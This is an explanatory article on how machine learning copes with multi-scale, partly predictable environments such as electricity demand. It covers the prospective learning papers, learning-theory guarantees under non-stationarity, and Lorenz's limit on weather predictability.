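# AI in environments that change on several scales and are only partly predictable

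## The claim, and what changing on several scales means

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. People use it to forecast the weather, the spread of a disease, the course of a patient's illness, the price of a house and the load on a power grid. All of these change at several speeds at once, and past data can only partly predict them. Researchers disagree about how well current AI works in such environments. In 2022 one group argued that the standard methods rest on the wrong assumptions about the future.

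Electricity demand changes on several time scales. In a typical city it falls at night, climbs in the morning and peaks in the late afternoon or evening. It also follows a weekly cycle, because many offices and factories close at weekends, and a yearly one, because people heat their homes in winter and cool them in summer. Over the years, demand drifts as the population grows and households buy heat pumps and electric cars. It can also change abruptly, as in a heatwave or during the lockdowns of 2020, when offices emptied within days.

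A forecaster can predict some of these parts of demand much further ahead than others. She can sketch the shape of demand on an ordinary Tuesday in March a year ahead, and she knows the dates of public holidays even earlier. She can predict the part that depends on temperature in detail only as far ahead as she can predict the temperature, which means days. She can be fairly confident about the direction of growth over several years, but not about its size. In January she can say that some week of the summer will probably be very hot, but not which week; five days beforehand she often can. Nothing in the demand figures of 2019 pointed to a lockdown, but once a government had announced one, forecasters knew that offices would close, and after a week of new data they had a fair idea of the new pattern. So it makes little sense to call an event foreseeable without giving the lead time, the interval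 between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about.

Scales can differ in size as well as speed. One household's electricity demand jumps whenever somebody boils a kettle, but the total demand of a million households is smooth because the individual jumps average out.

Forecasters often can't work on each scale separately, because the effects don't simply add up. Rooftop solar panels spread over a decade, but they change the daily cycle of demand on the grid by cutting it at midday. A heatwave lasts a week, but its effect on demand depends on how many air conditioners people bought over the previous ten years. Multi-scale dynamics means change that happens at several speeds or sizes at once, with each scale affecting the others. A system is partially predictable if the past allows forecasts that are better than chance but imperfect, and that get worse the further ahead they reach.

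### What the usual methods take for granted

To train a machine-learning model, a program adjusts it to fit a set of examples. Developers then test the model by measuring its errors on examples that were not in the training set. A benchmark is a test with fixed data and a fixed scoring method that many teams use to compare their models.

A good test score is usually taken as evidence of how a model will perform next year because the data are assumed to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example, past or future, is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution, so the test examples are a fair sample of future ones. Hourly electricity demand violates this assumption in two ways. Demand is similar in neighbouring hours, so the hours are not independent draws, and demand at 3 a.m. has a different distribution from demand at 6 p.m. Giving the model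 the hour and the date as inputs fixes much of this, but a lockdown or a decade of new heat pumps still changes the demand to expect at a given hour and date.

Another tradition, online learning, drops the assumption of an unchanging distribution. It makes the adversarial assumption instead, which allows any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chose to make the learner fail. Theorists cannot guarantee small errors against such an opponent, so they guarantee small regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best rule, in hindsight, from a stated set of rules. This guarantee holds for any sequence, but it only compares the learner with the rules in that set. If each rule predicts a single level of demand for all hours of the day, a learner could have almost no regret and still mispredict demand every night.

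### The claim of 2022 and what its authors later conceded

About forty researchers, most of them at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Pennsylvania, made the argument in 2022 as the Future Learning Collective. They published the revised paper, *Prospective Learning*, by De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, at the 2023 Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents. Their central point is that for many real problems the i.i.d. assumption can be too optimistic and the adversarial assumption too pessimistic, because real situations change on multiple scales of time and space in partly predictable ways. For such cases they proposed prospective learning, in which the learner produces a sequence of rules, one for each future time. They argued that it describes many problems that "currently stymie existing artificial intelligence solutions", lack a good explanation of how people and animals solve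 them, or both.

That wording is more careful than saying that AI cannot handle a changing world. It refers to many problems but doesn't count or list them, so readers have nothing to check it against. Because of the "or", a problem that AI solves well would still qualify if nobody understood how animals solve it. "Currently" refers to the early 2020s, so newer systems can make the statement false even if it was true when the group wrote it.

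The group cared about the difference between adapting and anticipating. When two tasks alternate on a regular schedule, many existing methods for learning a series of tasks will eventually master both, but will switch from one to the other shortly after each change. A prospective learner would know the schedule and switch on time. The group illustrated the problem with a small simulation in which two classification tasks with opposite correct answers alternated every 500 steps. A method that adjusted its rule slightly after each new example made a burst of errors at every switch and then recovered. A method that always used the rule with the best average record so far learned one task and failed at the other. The simulation did not include a prospective learner, and the group wrote only that they expected a reasonable one to do better.

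Two years later, some of the same researchers built one. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) gave a neural network the time as an extra input, proved that under certain conditions this kind of learner approaches the lowest achievable error, and showed it working on artificial data and on classification tasks made from standard collections of small images. The researchers themselves decided how the data and tasks would change over time. At the end of the paper, they conceded that it remains to be seen in exactly which real-world applications such methods will outperform standard learning.

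Their follow-up work has not closed that gap. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) reports results on constructed tasks and describes them as preliminary. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to learners whose actions have consequences, tests it on a simulated track seven cells long, and leaves complex real-world environments to future work. The diagnosis of the two assumptions therefore deserves serious consideration, but evidence that it explains failures in actual grids or hospitals has to come from elsewhere.

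This criticism applies most to the parts of machine learning that developed around classifying images and text, where the date seemed not to matter. In their comparison of research fields, De Silva and colleagues list forecasting as one that already treats data as a process in time, where the best rule may differ at each time step. Electricity demand forecasters, for example, have included the hour, weekday and season in their models for decades.

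### Shifts, delays and feedback

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It comes in several forms, which require different fixes.

- The inputs can change. A summer arrives that is hotter than any in the training data, and the model has to give an answer for temperatures it has never met, even if people still respond to heat as they did.
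- The frequency of the labels can change, a label being the correct answer that the model tries to predict. During a flu epidemic more of the patients who walk into a clinic have flu, though flu looks the same in each of them. A model trained in a quiet season will then give probabilities of flu that are too low.
- The link between input and label can change. In a lockdown a cold Tuesday at eight in the morning no longer produces the demand of a cold Tuesday at eight. The inputs look perfectly normal, which makes this form hard to notice until the errors come in.

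If x is the input and y is the label, these are changes in P(x), P(y) and P(y given x). Real events combine these changes. A lockdown, for example, also changes which patients come to a hospital.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a problem in which the data at each time t come from their own distribution. The learner has data up to time T and must keep its expected error low at time T+1, under a distribution it has no data from. The paper proposes fitting the model to a window of past periods and giving them different weights, because distributions close together in time are often more alike than distant ones.

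That reasoning is sound for slow drift but fails for cycles, since demand at eight on Monday morning is much closer to demand at eight the Monday before than to demand five hours earlier. No single window length suits all the scales either. A two-week window picks up a lockdown quickly, but in spring it contains no summer data. A three-year window covers three summers but blends the lockdown in with many ordinary weeks.

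Bai, Shuai and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty in their experiments. They represented time for their network in two ways, as sine and cosine waves and as powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on). When two tasks alternated every ten steps, the waves worked best and the powers did badly. The powers worked best when the boundary between two classes moved steadily in one direction. Electricity demand both cycles and drifts, so a forecaster needs both kinds of description. Whoever gives a model the date therefore also has to guess what kind of pattern to expect over time.

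Label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true answer, limits how fast any system can correct itself. A forecast of tomorrow's demand can be checked against the meters by tomorrow night. A company that predicts house prices may wait months for a sale, and a prediction that a patient will survive five years takes five years to confirm. If the link between inputs and labels changes in the meantime, errors accumulate unnoticed.

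Feedback is the effect of a system's own predictions on the data that follow. Bai and colleagues give the example of early spam filters, whose designers treated the stream of messages as fixed. Once a filter was in use, spammers rewrote their messages to get past it. Feedback can also be helpful, as when a power grid operator forecasts a shortage for six o'clock and asks factories to cut their use. The factories do, and demand comes in below the forecast, so comparing the forecast with metered demand would count a useful warning as an error.

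The table compares six environments on these points. The entries are rough, and the time horizons vary from place to place.

| Environment | Fast change | Slow change | What is foreseeable | What is not | Do people react to the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | Hour of the day, temperature | Seasons, new appliances, growth | Daily and weekly shape months ahead; effect of the weather days ahead | The date of a heatwave months ahead; a sudden lockdown | Somewhat: large users cut back when operators warn of a peak |
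| Weather | Gusts and thunderstorms, within minutes or hours | Seasons, ocean temperatures, a warming climate | Large storms days ahead; the usual range for the season | The exact spot of a thunderstorm tomorrow; the weather on one day next season | People do, but the weather does not change in response |
| Epidemic | New infections, day by day | Immunity, new variants, seasons | The next week or two, while behaviour stays steady | When a new variant will appear; how far the public will change its habits | Strongly: people stay at home and the predicted wave shrinks |
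| Hospital | A patient's pulse and blood pressure; today's admissions | Treatments, mix of patients, record-keeping | Winter crowding; the usual course of common illnesses | A major accident; many sudden complications | Yes: staff treat the patient whom the model flags, and the harm may not occur |
| Housing market | Offers, listings, interest rates | Incomes, construction, migration | Seasonal swings; some momentum in prices | Most turning points; hidden defects in one house | Yes: buyers and sellers consult published estimates when they bargain |
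| City traffic | Braking, signals, a blocked lane | Roadworks, new housing, travel habits | Rush hours, match days | A crash; a power cut that darkens the signals | Yes: drivers crowd onto the road that an app shows as clear |

### Three explanations of a bad result

When an AI system does badly in one of these environments, that failure alone is weak evidence about the 2022 claim, because it may have any of three explanations, which lead to different conclusions.

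**The event was unpredictable.** No method could have foreseen it from the data available at the time. De Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a toy process, a string of zeros and ones in which each digit has a 90% chance of differing from the one before it. Somebody who knows the rule and today's digit can predict the next digit with 90% accuracy. By simple arithmetic, that accuracy falls to 82% for two steps ahead, about 55% for ten, and barely above 50% for twenty. At a hundred steps, 50% is effectively the best accuracy any forecaster can expect.

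**The system missed structure.** The change was predictable from the available data, but the system did not make use of that. The simulated track of Bai, Acharyya and colleagues is a clear example. Food alternated between two places on the track, and three standard algorithms that learn from reward had to collect it. Without the time as an input, they never reached the best possible result, however long they trained. With the time added, all three reached it, though orders of magnitude more slowly than the researchers' own method.

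**The comparison was unfair.** Perhaps the rival forecast had later information or a shorter lead time, or the score penalized the system for something its users don't care about. A comparison can also unfairly favor the system, for example when its developers test it with the temperatures that actually occurred, which no forecaster has in advance.

A demand model that forecasts a week ahead, with training data ending in February 2020, can show all of these. Its errors in the first days of a lockdown come from an event with no warning signs in the demand data. If it still forecasts full offices a month later, when four weeks of new readings are available, it is missing structure. And if critics keep the model frozen but compare it with an engineer who revises her forecast each morning, they are comparing working arrangements as much as forecasters.

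Checking the comparison first helps, because the other two explanations depend on it. If a rival with the same information and lead time did reliably better, there was a pattern to find. If nobody did better, the event may have been unpredictable, or perhaps nobody has found the pattern yet. A long record of failure by many different methods makes unpredictability more likely but doesn't prove it.

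A claim that AI is "stymied" or "defeated" therefore needs something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is with a basic rule, such as forecasting that demand in each hour will equal demand in the same hour a week earlier. A physical model, where one exists, as it does for the weather, is a harder test because it includes knowledge that is not in the training data. An organisation deciding what to buy often cares most about the comparison with a human expert.

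Whether an AI model seems to forecast well can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's forecasts of tomorrow's demand are off by 3% on average, while the control-room engineer's are off by 2.5% and a rule that repeats demand from the same hour last week is off by 5%. Forecasters often report skill, which is one minus the model's error divided by the comparator's error. Compared with the rule, the model has a skill of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, a large improvement. Compared with the engineer, it has a skill of 1 − 3/2.5 = −0.2, which means its forecasts are worse than hers.

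In their 2024 tests, De Silva and colleagues compared their learner with three methods whose answer, once trained, stayed the same for all future times, and measured errors over a long future without retraining. They left out time-series forecasting methods because, they said, these usually ignore other inputs, look ahead only a preset distance, and suit simple signals better than images. That choice is reasonable for image tasks. But electricity demand is a single number, and operators retrain their models as data arrive, so the omitted methods are the most important comparison there.

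## What learning theory guarantees when the future changes

According to the 2022 diagnosis, one standard assumption about the future is too optimistic and the other is too pessimistic. Each assumption comes with a mathematical guarantee, so we can test this diagnosis by working out how useful each guarantee is in a world that changes on a schedule.

De Silva and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, used a simple process as an example of data that are independent but not identically distributed. Each day has a label, 0 or 1, which is independent of the labels on other days. The label is 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days. Someone who knows this answers 0 on odd days and 1 on even days, and is wrong 20% of the time. Nobody can do better, because the remaining error is due to noise. Someone who gives the same answer every day is wrong on 20% of half the days and 80% of the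 other half, so 50% overall.

### The guarantee for an unchanging distribution

Theorists call the i.i.d. guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Write R(h) for the risk of a rule h, which is its expected loss on a new example. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The learner sees n examples and picks a rule ĥ from a stated set, in which the best rule is h′. The set is PAC-learnable if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, some finite n is enough to ensure that

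P( R(ĥ) − R(h′) < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With enough examples, the learner will probably pick a rule that is nearly as good as the best one in the set. For a set of N rules, (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ) examples are enough for the learner to come within ε of the best rule's error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, if it picks the rule with the fewest errors on those examples.

Suppose a developer draws past days at random and records only their labels, about half of which are 1. She has two rules, "always 0" and "always 1". By the formula, about 3,500 days are enough to bring her within five percentage points of the better rule with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds but is useless to her, because even the better rule is wrong about half the time. If she also records whether each day was odd or even, she has four rules, since she can answer 0 or 1 for each kind of day. About 4,060 days are then enough to bring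 her within five points of the best of the four, which is wrong 20% of the time.

The i.i.d. guarantee covers this changing world once the input includes whether the date is odd or even, but it does not cover a future with a different mix of odd and even days. A developer who collected data only on odd days would settle on "always 0", measure a 20% error on her test set, and then see an 80% error on even days.

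### The guarantee against an opponent

Online learning limits the learner's regret, its extra loss compared with the best single rule in a stated set. Hedge, a standard algorithm, starts by giving every rule the same weight. Each day it follows one rule, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. When the true label arrives, Hedge multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by a number slightly below one. If that number is chosen well, the expected regret after T days with N rules is at most √(T ln N / 2) for any sequence of labels. The bound divided by T goes to zero as T grows, so in the long run Hedge does about as well per day as the best rule in the set.

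The table applies this bound to the alternating label over 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

| Rules that Hedge compares itself with | Number of rules | Expected errors of the best rule | Extra errors the bound allows | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 59 | 50.6% |
| These two and the two alternating rules | 4 | 2,000 | 83 | 20.8% |
| Every pattern that repeats after 19 days or fewer | About a million | 2,000 | 263 | 22.6% |
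| Every pattern that repeats after 366 days | 2 to the power 366 | 2,000 | 1,126 | 31.3% |

With two rules, Hedge won't do better than 50% here, although the bound would allow it because it only limits the errors from above. Hedge's weights depend on how often each rule has been wrong so far, and those totals carry almost no information about whether tomorrow is odd or even. With four rules, one has far fewer errors than the others after a few weeks, so Hedge gives it most of the weight.

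The alternating label therefore doesn't refute adversarial theory. The guarantee is as good as the rules the learner is compared with, and it looked so pessimistic because the list had only two rules. The same applies to the simulation in the 2022 paper, where De Silva and colleagues showed two online methods failing on tasks that swapped at regular intervals. Both methods were compared with a single fixed boundary, so low regret would not have meant low error.

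Adding rules raises the bound only slightly at first, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from four rules to a million adds less than two percentage points. But a forecaster who allows for any yearly pattern at all, one day at a time, gives up more than ten points even with 27 years of data, as the last row of the table shows. Assuming something about the shape of the year, for instance that neighbouring days behave alike, avoids most of that loss.

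### Limiting how much the world may change

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one rule for the whole period. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that compares the learner with the best decision on each day. Nobody can guarantee a small dynamic regret against an arbitrary sequence, so theorists cap the total amount of change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, called this cap a variation budget. They found sharp conditions on the budget under which a learner can still reach the best possible long-run average, and they called the extra difficulty compared with an unchanging world the "price of non-stationarity". Their methods use ideas from the adversarial theory, so the two traditions are less separate than the 2022 paper suggests.

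The amount of the budget a world uses is the sum, over all pairs of consecutive days, of the largest change in any available decision's expected loss. In the alternating world, the expected loss of answering 1 is 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days, so it changes by 0.6 every night, which adds up to about 6,000 over 10,000 days. A world that behaves like an odd day for years and then switches once, without warning, to behaving like an even day uses 0.6 in total. A world that drifts slowly from the first behaviour to the second over the 27 years also uses 0.6.

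The guarantee is useful only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of days. A single break and slow drift both meet that condition, but steady alternation adds 0.6 to the budget every day, so the bound allows a fixed amount of extra loss per day indefinitely. This kind of budget counts all change, predictable or not, so alternation gets no useful guarantee even though it is the most predictable of the three worlds.

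Recent work still has this problem. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) sets a budget for changes in the gradient (slope) of the loss and assumes that this budget divided by the number of periods goes to zero. The assumption allows occasional shifts between regimes and small changes in every period, but not a large change that recurs on a schedule.

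This is simple to fix, at least when the cycle is known. The learner can decide for two days at a time, choosing one answer for the odd day and one for the even day. Each pair of answers then has the same expected loss in every two-day block, so the variation drops from 6,000 to zero, even though the environment behaves as before.

### Online learning with a forecast built in

In *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012) describe a learner that guesses the next losses from what has happened so far and uses that guess when it decides. They call the rule for guessing a "predictable process". If the rule describes the sequence well, the bound on regret is tighter than the worst-case one, and if it doesn't, the usual worst-case guarantee still holds. They also showed that, under various assumptions about the feedback, the learner can start with several rules and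 learn which to trust as it goes.

This is a middle way between the i.i.d. and adversarial assumptions, and it came ten years before the claim that the field needed one. In the 2022 paper, De Silva and colleagues wrote that online learning makes no attempt to predict the future. That fairly describes the methods they simulated, but not the whole field.

It doesn't fully solve the alternating label, though, because the tighter bound is still a bound on regret. If the learner is compared only with "always 0" and "always 1", even zero regret guarantees only that its error is at most 50%. The learner may well do better in practice by using its guesses, but guaranteeing an error near 20% requires including an alternating rule in the comparison.

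### A timetable and a surprise at the same time

Few real environments change only on a fixed schedule. Suppose now that the label alternates without noise, but in one of two hidden regimes. In regime A it is 0 on odd days and 1 on even days, and in regime B it is the reverse. Each night the regime flips with probability 0.01, so a regime lasts 100 days on average. This environment changes on two scales, with a fast alternation that is completely predictable and slow regime changes that are only partly predictable.

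Today's label and today's date together reveal today's regime. Let p be the probability that the same regime holds k days from now, and q the probability that the other one does. Each night 1% of p moves over to q and 1% of q moves over to p, so the difference p − q shrinks by a factor of 0.98. The difference starts at 1 and is 0.98^k after k days. The best forecaster bets on the current regime and is wrong with probability

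q = (1 − 0.98^k) / 2

The error rate is 1% for predictions one day ahead, 6.6% at seven days, 23% at thirty and 43% at a hundred. No method that uses only past labels can do better, because the flips come without warning.

A learner that uses the calendar but treats all past days alike will, after some years, have data from both regimes in about equal amounts. The two alternating rules then fit its data about equally well, and it is wrong half the time even about tomorrow. A learner that ignores the calendar but uses the latest label can predict that tomorrow will be the opposite of today, and is wrong only 1% of the time. If an engineer fits the right alternating rule today and keeps it for 100 days, it will be wrong on about 29% of them, compared with 1% if the engineer refits it every evening. If each label takes 30 days to arrive, the lowest possible error rate for predicting today's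 label is 23%, because the newest regime that anyone can identify is a month old.

### Prospective risk

De Silva and colleagues built their 2024 theory around the entire future. A hypothesis h in this theory is a sequence of rules, one for each time step. Its prospective risk at time t is

Rₜ(h) = E[ long-run average of ℓ(s, hₛ(xₛ), yₛ) over all s after t, given the data up to t ]

where ℓ is the loss and hₛ is the rule for time s. (If the average never settles down, the definition takes the highest level that it keeps returning to.) The prospective Bayes risk is the lowest value that any learner with the same data can achieve.

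In the alternating world, the Bayes risk is 0.2, as expected. In the world with hidden regimes, it is 0.5 because the risk is averaged over an infinite future, which gives the first hundred days no weight. By this measure, a forecaster that predicts the coming week very well scores no better than random guessing.

De Silva and colleagues recognise the difficulty. For processes that settle into a long-run distribution, they suggest a discounted risk, in which the loss k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow gets 10% of the weight and the next seven days together get just over half. Their example is the string of digits in which each digit differs from the one before with probability 0.9. Without discounting, the best achievable risk is 0.5. With γ = 0.9 it is

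1/2 − (1 − γ)λ / (2(1 − γλ)) = 0.357

where λ = 0.8 is the factor by which knowledge of the current digit fades at each step. The same formula works for the hidden regimes, with λ = 0.98. It gives 0.085 for γ = 0.9 and 0.34 for γ = 0.99. So in one and the same world, the best possible risk is 8.5%, 34% or 50%, depending on how much the user cares about the distant future. Anyone who reports that a learner "fails" on a process like this has to state the weighting first.

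### The theorem and its conditions

Ordinary empirical risk minimisation picks the rule with the fewest errors on past data. The prospective version picks the sequence of rules with the lowest average loss on past data, scoring each rule only on its own time step. In the theorem, the learner minimises the largest of several running averages. For the alternating label, this means solving two ordinary learning problems, one on odd days and one on even days.

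De Silva and colleagues proved that, after enough time, the risk of this learner lies within any chosen ε of the Bayes risk with probability at least 1 − δ. They needed three conditions:

- The process belongs to a finite family of possible processes.
- The learner searches a set of rule sequences that grows as data arrive, and the best sequence in the set approaches the Bayes risk.
- For all sequences in the set at once, the average loss on past data approaches the average loss over the future.

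They also showed that the last two conditions can be met whenever some countable set of sequences comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. Cycles are the clearest case. The learner doesn't need to know the cycle's length, as long as that length has some upper limit. The data the learner needs grows at most in proportion to the length.

A learner that ignores time can fail completely on such processes, as it does on the alternating label, or it can fail partially. In one construction there are three possible inputs, and the correct answer flips between odd and even steps for only one of them. A fixed rule beats chance because it gets the other two inputs right, but it can never reach the Bayes risk.

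The theorem extends PAC learning, but its conditions are strong. The third applies the i.i.d. idea to how the right rule changes. The rule may change every day, but the pattern of change must be visible in the past and must continue. Apart from special cases such as cycles, the theorem also doesn't specify how long "enough time" is, so an engineer with ten years of meter readings can't use it to find out whether ten years is enough.

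The guarantee also has a gap for partly predictable processes. De Silva and colleagues extended the theorem to discounted risk on the condition that a hypothesis's excess discounted risk is at most a constant times its excess undiscounted risk. Their own string of digits violates this condition, because every hypothesis has an undiscounted risk of 0.5, and so an excess of zero, while some hypotheses have a clearly lower discounted risk than others. In their simulation, a learner did converge to 0.357 on this string, but it was designed for the task and computed its forecast from an estimate of how often the digits change.

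### Image tasks on a timetable

For their larger experiments, De Silva and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They made four tasks from each, using classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10, and numbered the labels from 1 within each task. An image from class 4 is therefore labelled 4 in the first task and 1 in the second. The tasks repeated in a fixed cycle, switching every 10 time steps. Random guessing among the current task's labels gives a risk of 0.742.

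The experiments compared a network that received the time as an extra input with three baselines. Follow-the-leader fits one network to all the past data. Online gradient descent updates its network once per step, using the last eight examples. Bayesian gradient descent learns a series of tasks without being told when they change. The network that received the time came close to the Bayes risk on both collections, and all three baselines did far worse. On a simpler artificial problem, in which two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 20 steps, the risk of the network that received the time went to zero.

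Six of the ten classes appear in two tasks with different labels. If the classes within each task are equally common, a network that recognises every picture perfectly but always gives it the same label is still wrong about 35% of the time. The researchers froze each baseline's answers for the whole remaining future when scoring it, so no baseline could have a lower error rate than that. The experiment therefore shows that a neural network can learn a timetable from examples if it receives the time as an input, but it doesn't answer the broader question of whether current methods fail. The comparison left out the natural rival from online learning, a method like Hedge with periodic rules.

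The network's performance depended heavily on how it received the time. It got 25 pairs of sine and cosine waves, with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. The four tasks lasted 10 steps each and repeated every 40 steps, so one pair had exactly the right period. With the wave frequencies that are standard in language models, the network did poorly on the digits. Feeding the waves in alongside the photographs instead of at a later layer raised its risk on CIFAR-10 by almost 0.2.

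Three further experiments added chance, and together they are more informative than the fixed cycle. In one, the pair of tasks in play changed every 10 steps, while the switches within a pair were random. In another, the task changed at random but returned to the first task every 10 steps. The network with the time did well in both. In the third, the task changed at random with no schedule, and the network with the time did no better than follow-the-leader, even when the researchers discounted the future with γ = 0.95. There was little to gain in that experiment, because by the formula above, a forecaster who used the current task could have lowered the risk on the two-class problem only from 0.5 to about 0.42. Still, the result fits the hidden regimes, since knowing the date doesn't help a forecaster follow a change that doesn't depend on it.

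### The wrong kind of time

In the first 2025 sequel, by Bai and colleagues, waves suited alternating tasks because a network with a few powers of time can't express an oscillation that goes on forever. Powers of time suited a steady trend, since a network with waves alone has no good way to express a trend that never comes back.

The theorem's second condition is that the set of rule sequences contains good ones, so whoever designs the learner has to include them. The learner can use data to choose among the patterns it was given, but not to find one that the designer left out. In these experiments, the designers knew which pattern to include because they had written the process themselves. This is fairly easy for electricity demand, where the length of the weekly cycle is known, but harder for an epidemic, where nobody knows in advance when changes will come.

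Bai and colleagues found that the learner also did well when the number of examples per time step varied at random and some steps were missing. It was much less efficient when it could see each example only once and had to update immediately. On the alternating tasks, a network that could go over its stored data repeatedly reached the best possible risk after about 250 examples, while one that saw each example once needed nearly ten times as many. An ensemble of decision trees with time as an input learned faster than the neural network, both on the alternating tasks and on a process with random switches.

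### An early test of language models

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, De Silva and colleagues tested whether language models can do prospective learning. They gave Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, an English description of the kind of process and 1 to 100 of its outcomes, then asked for the 20 most likely next ones. The processes were independent draws, the odd-and-even alternation, and the string of digits that tends to switch. Over 100 repetitions of each, the models' forecasts didn't improve with more examples. Their risk stayed above the best achievable even on independent draws, the easiest case.

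The question itself may explain part of this. If each outcome is 1 with probability 0.8, the best forecast of the next twenty is all 1s. A model that understands the process perfectly but continues it with a realistic mixture of 1s and 0s is wrong 32% of the time on average, instead of 20%. But the models were also bad at producing such mixtures, so this can't be the whole explanation. Of two larger models of the time, ChatGPT handled the independent draws correctly but not the other two processes, and GPT-4o described the right steps for the switching string but didn't complete the forecast.

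De Silva and colleagues wrote that the experiment doesn't settle whether language models can learn prospectively. It used small models that had to answer without working anything out first, so it is poor evidence about the much larger systems of 2026.

### The clock or the history

A learner can predict an alternating label without a clock by using a long enough stretch of past labels to work out which days are which. Many forecasting methods work this way, and a different theory from three other researchers starts from the same idea.

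Hazan, Shalev Shwartz and Srebro (2025), in *Research Program*, agree with the 2022 group that neither standard framework fits systems that evolve over time. In their view, PAC learning treats weather maps as independent snapshots, and online learning allows an opponent to produce any sequence, though real air obeys the laws of physics. They propose studying systems with a hidden state, such as the full motion of the atmosphere, which a learner observes only partially, for example through weather station readings.

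Dynamic learnability is a stricter criterion than low regret. A class of systems is learnable in this sense if, after some waiting time T(ε), the learner's expected loss on the next observation is within ε of the best possible at every step. Low regret requires this only on average. For one class of linear systems, the waiting time has been shown to grow roughly like 1/ε, regardless of how many hidden variables the system has. The learner passes past observations through a fixed set of filters and learns how to weight the results, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the hidden variables.

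This gives some hope for large systems whose observable behaviour is simple. But in chaotic systems, small errors about the hidden state grow exponentially, and Hazan and colleagues regard this as an obstacle inherent to the system that no algorithm can remove. Their definitions also assume that the laws of the system stay the same, so they don't cover a power grid during a lockdown or a hospital that changes its treatments. They list systems with changing laws as an open problem and ask whether abrupt changes are harder to handle than gradual ones.

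So a learner for the two-scale world needs the date to determine where it is in a known cycle, and recent labels to determine which regime is in force. The published prospective learners mostly use the date, while Hazan and colleagues' method uses the history. Electricity forecasters commonly use both.

### When the learner also acts

A prospective learner's actions, unlike its predictions, affect the situations it faces later, so its mistakes can have lasting effects. In the second 2025 sequel, Bai and colleagues proved that an acting learner which minimises a weighted sum of past losses approaches the best possible policy, under conditions much like those of the 2024 theorem. The result again concerns the limit of unlimited data, and they leave open how fast the learner approaches that policy.

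On the seven-cell track, food appears on a schedule at two places three steps apart, then shrinks quickly. The best strategy is to leave while some food remains, travel three steps without any, and arrive just as the other place refills. An agent that always goes for the nearest gain stays too long.

Bai and colleagues' agent learns from experience how much food to expect at a given place and time, and how much it can expect to collect in total from there onwards. It plans six moves ahead with three options per move, which gives 729 possible paths. For each path, it adds the expected food along the way to the estimated value of the end point. It then makes the first move of the best path and plans again. After 200 steps of nearly random wandering, it needed about 20 more to reach the best possible result. A version that kept exploring at random needed about four times as much data.

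The agent has an advantage over the standard algorithms on this track because it can list every path. Listing them all becomes impossible as places and options multiply, so the researchers suggest smarter search for larger problems. The food also comes and goes at fixed times whatever the agent does, so the agent's moves change only its own position, and the experiment has none of the feedback that spam filters face.

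## How far ahead a system with many scales can be forecast

In the example with two hidden regimes, forecasts got worse with lead time because the regime switched at random. The atmosphere follows deterministic physical laws, but weather forecasts also fail at long lead times because nobody can measure the air exactly and small measurement errors grow. The predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which no forecast beats the long-run average. Failing to beat that average beyond the horizon doesn't show that a forecasting method is at fault, so anyone judging the method needs to know roughly where the horizon lies.

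Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, does not by itself set a fixed limit on how far ahead a system can be forecast. Suppose that errors in a chaotic system double every two days, however small they are. Halving the initial error then extends useful forecasts by two days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate extend them by about twenty. Better measurements can keep extending the forecasts without limit, though slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this is not true of the atmosphere, because it has many scales of motion.

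### Lorenz's argument

Air moves in eddies of every size, from waves as wide as a continent to gusts in a street, and the small ones change fastest. Lorenz followed an error up through these sizes:

1. The forecast starts with an error in eddies too small for the instruments to see.
2. This error grows until the small eddies in the forecast resemble the real ones no better than randomly chosen eddies would. It can't grow any further at that size, so meteorologists call it saturated.
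3. The misplaced small eddies push the larger ones around them off course, and errors appear in eddies about twice the size.
4. The same thing happens there, but more slowly, and then at the next size up, until the error reaches the largest weather systems.

Better instruments catch smaller eddies, so the error starts further down and has more steps to climb. But the added steps are the quickest ones. In Lorenz's calculation, the time for each step was proportional to the size of the eddies to the power 2/3, so halving the size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. Suppose, as a round figure, that the step up to the largest scale takes 4 days. An error that starts at an infinitely small size then needs

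4 + 2.52 + 1.59 + 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.63) = 10.8 days

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. If the largest eddies are 6,400 km across and an observing network captures everything larger than 200 km, the error must double in scale five times to reach the largest eddies, which takes 9.7 days. Perfect knowledge of all the smaller eddies would extend the forecast by only 1.1 days.

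The 4 days here are only an illustration. As Lorenz (1975) pointed out, the theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays but does not give the rate, and the first estimates of the rate came from very simple numerical models. His 1969 calculation put the limit at about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest scales. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, put Lorenz's overall limit at slightly over two weeks and noted that recent studies with the models of major weather centres agree.

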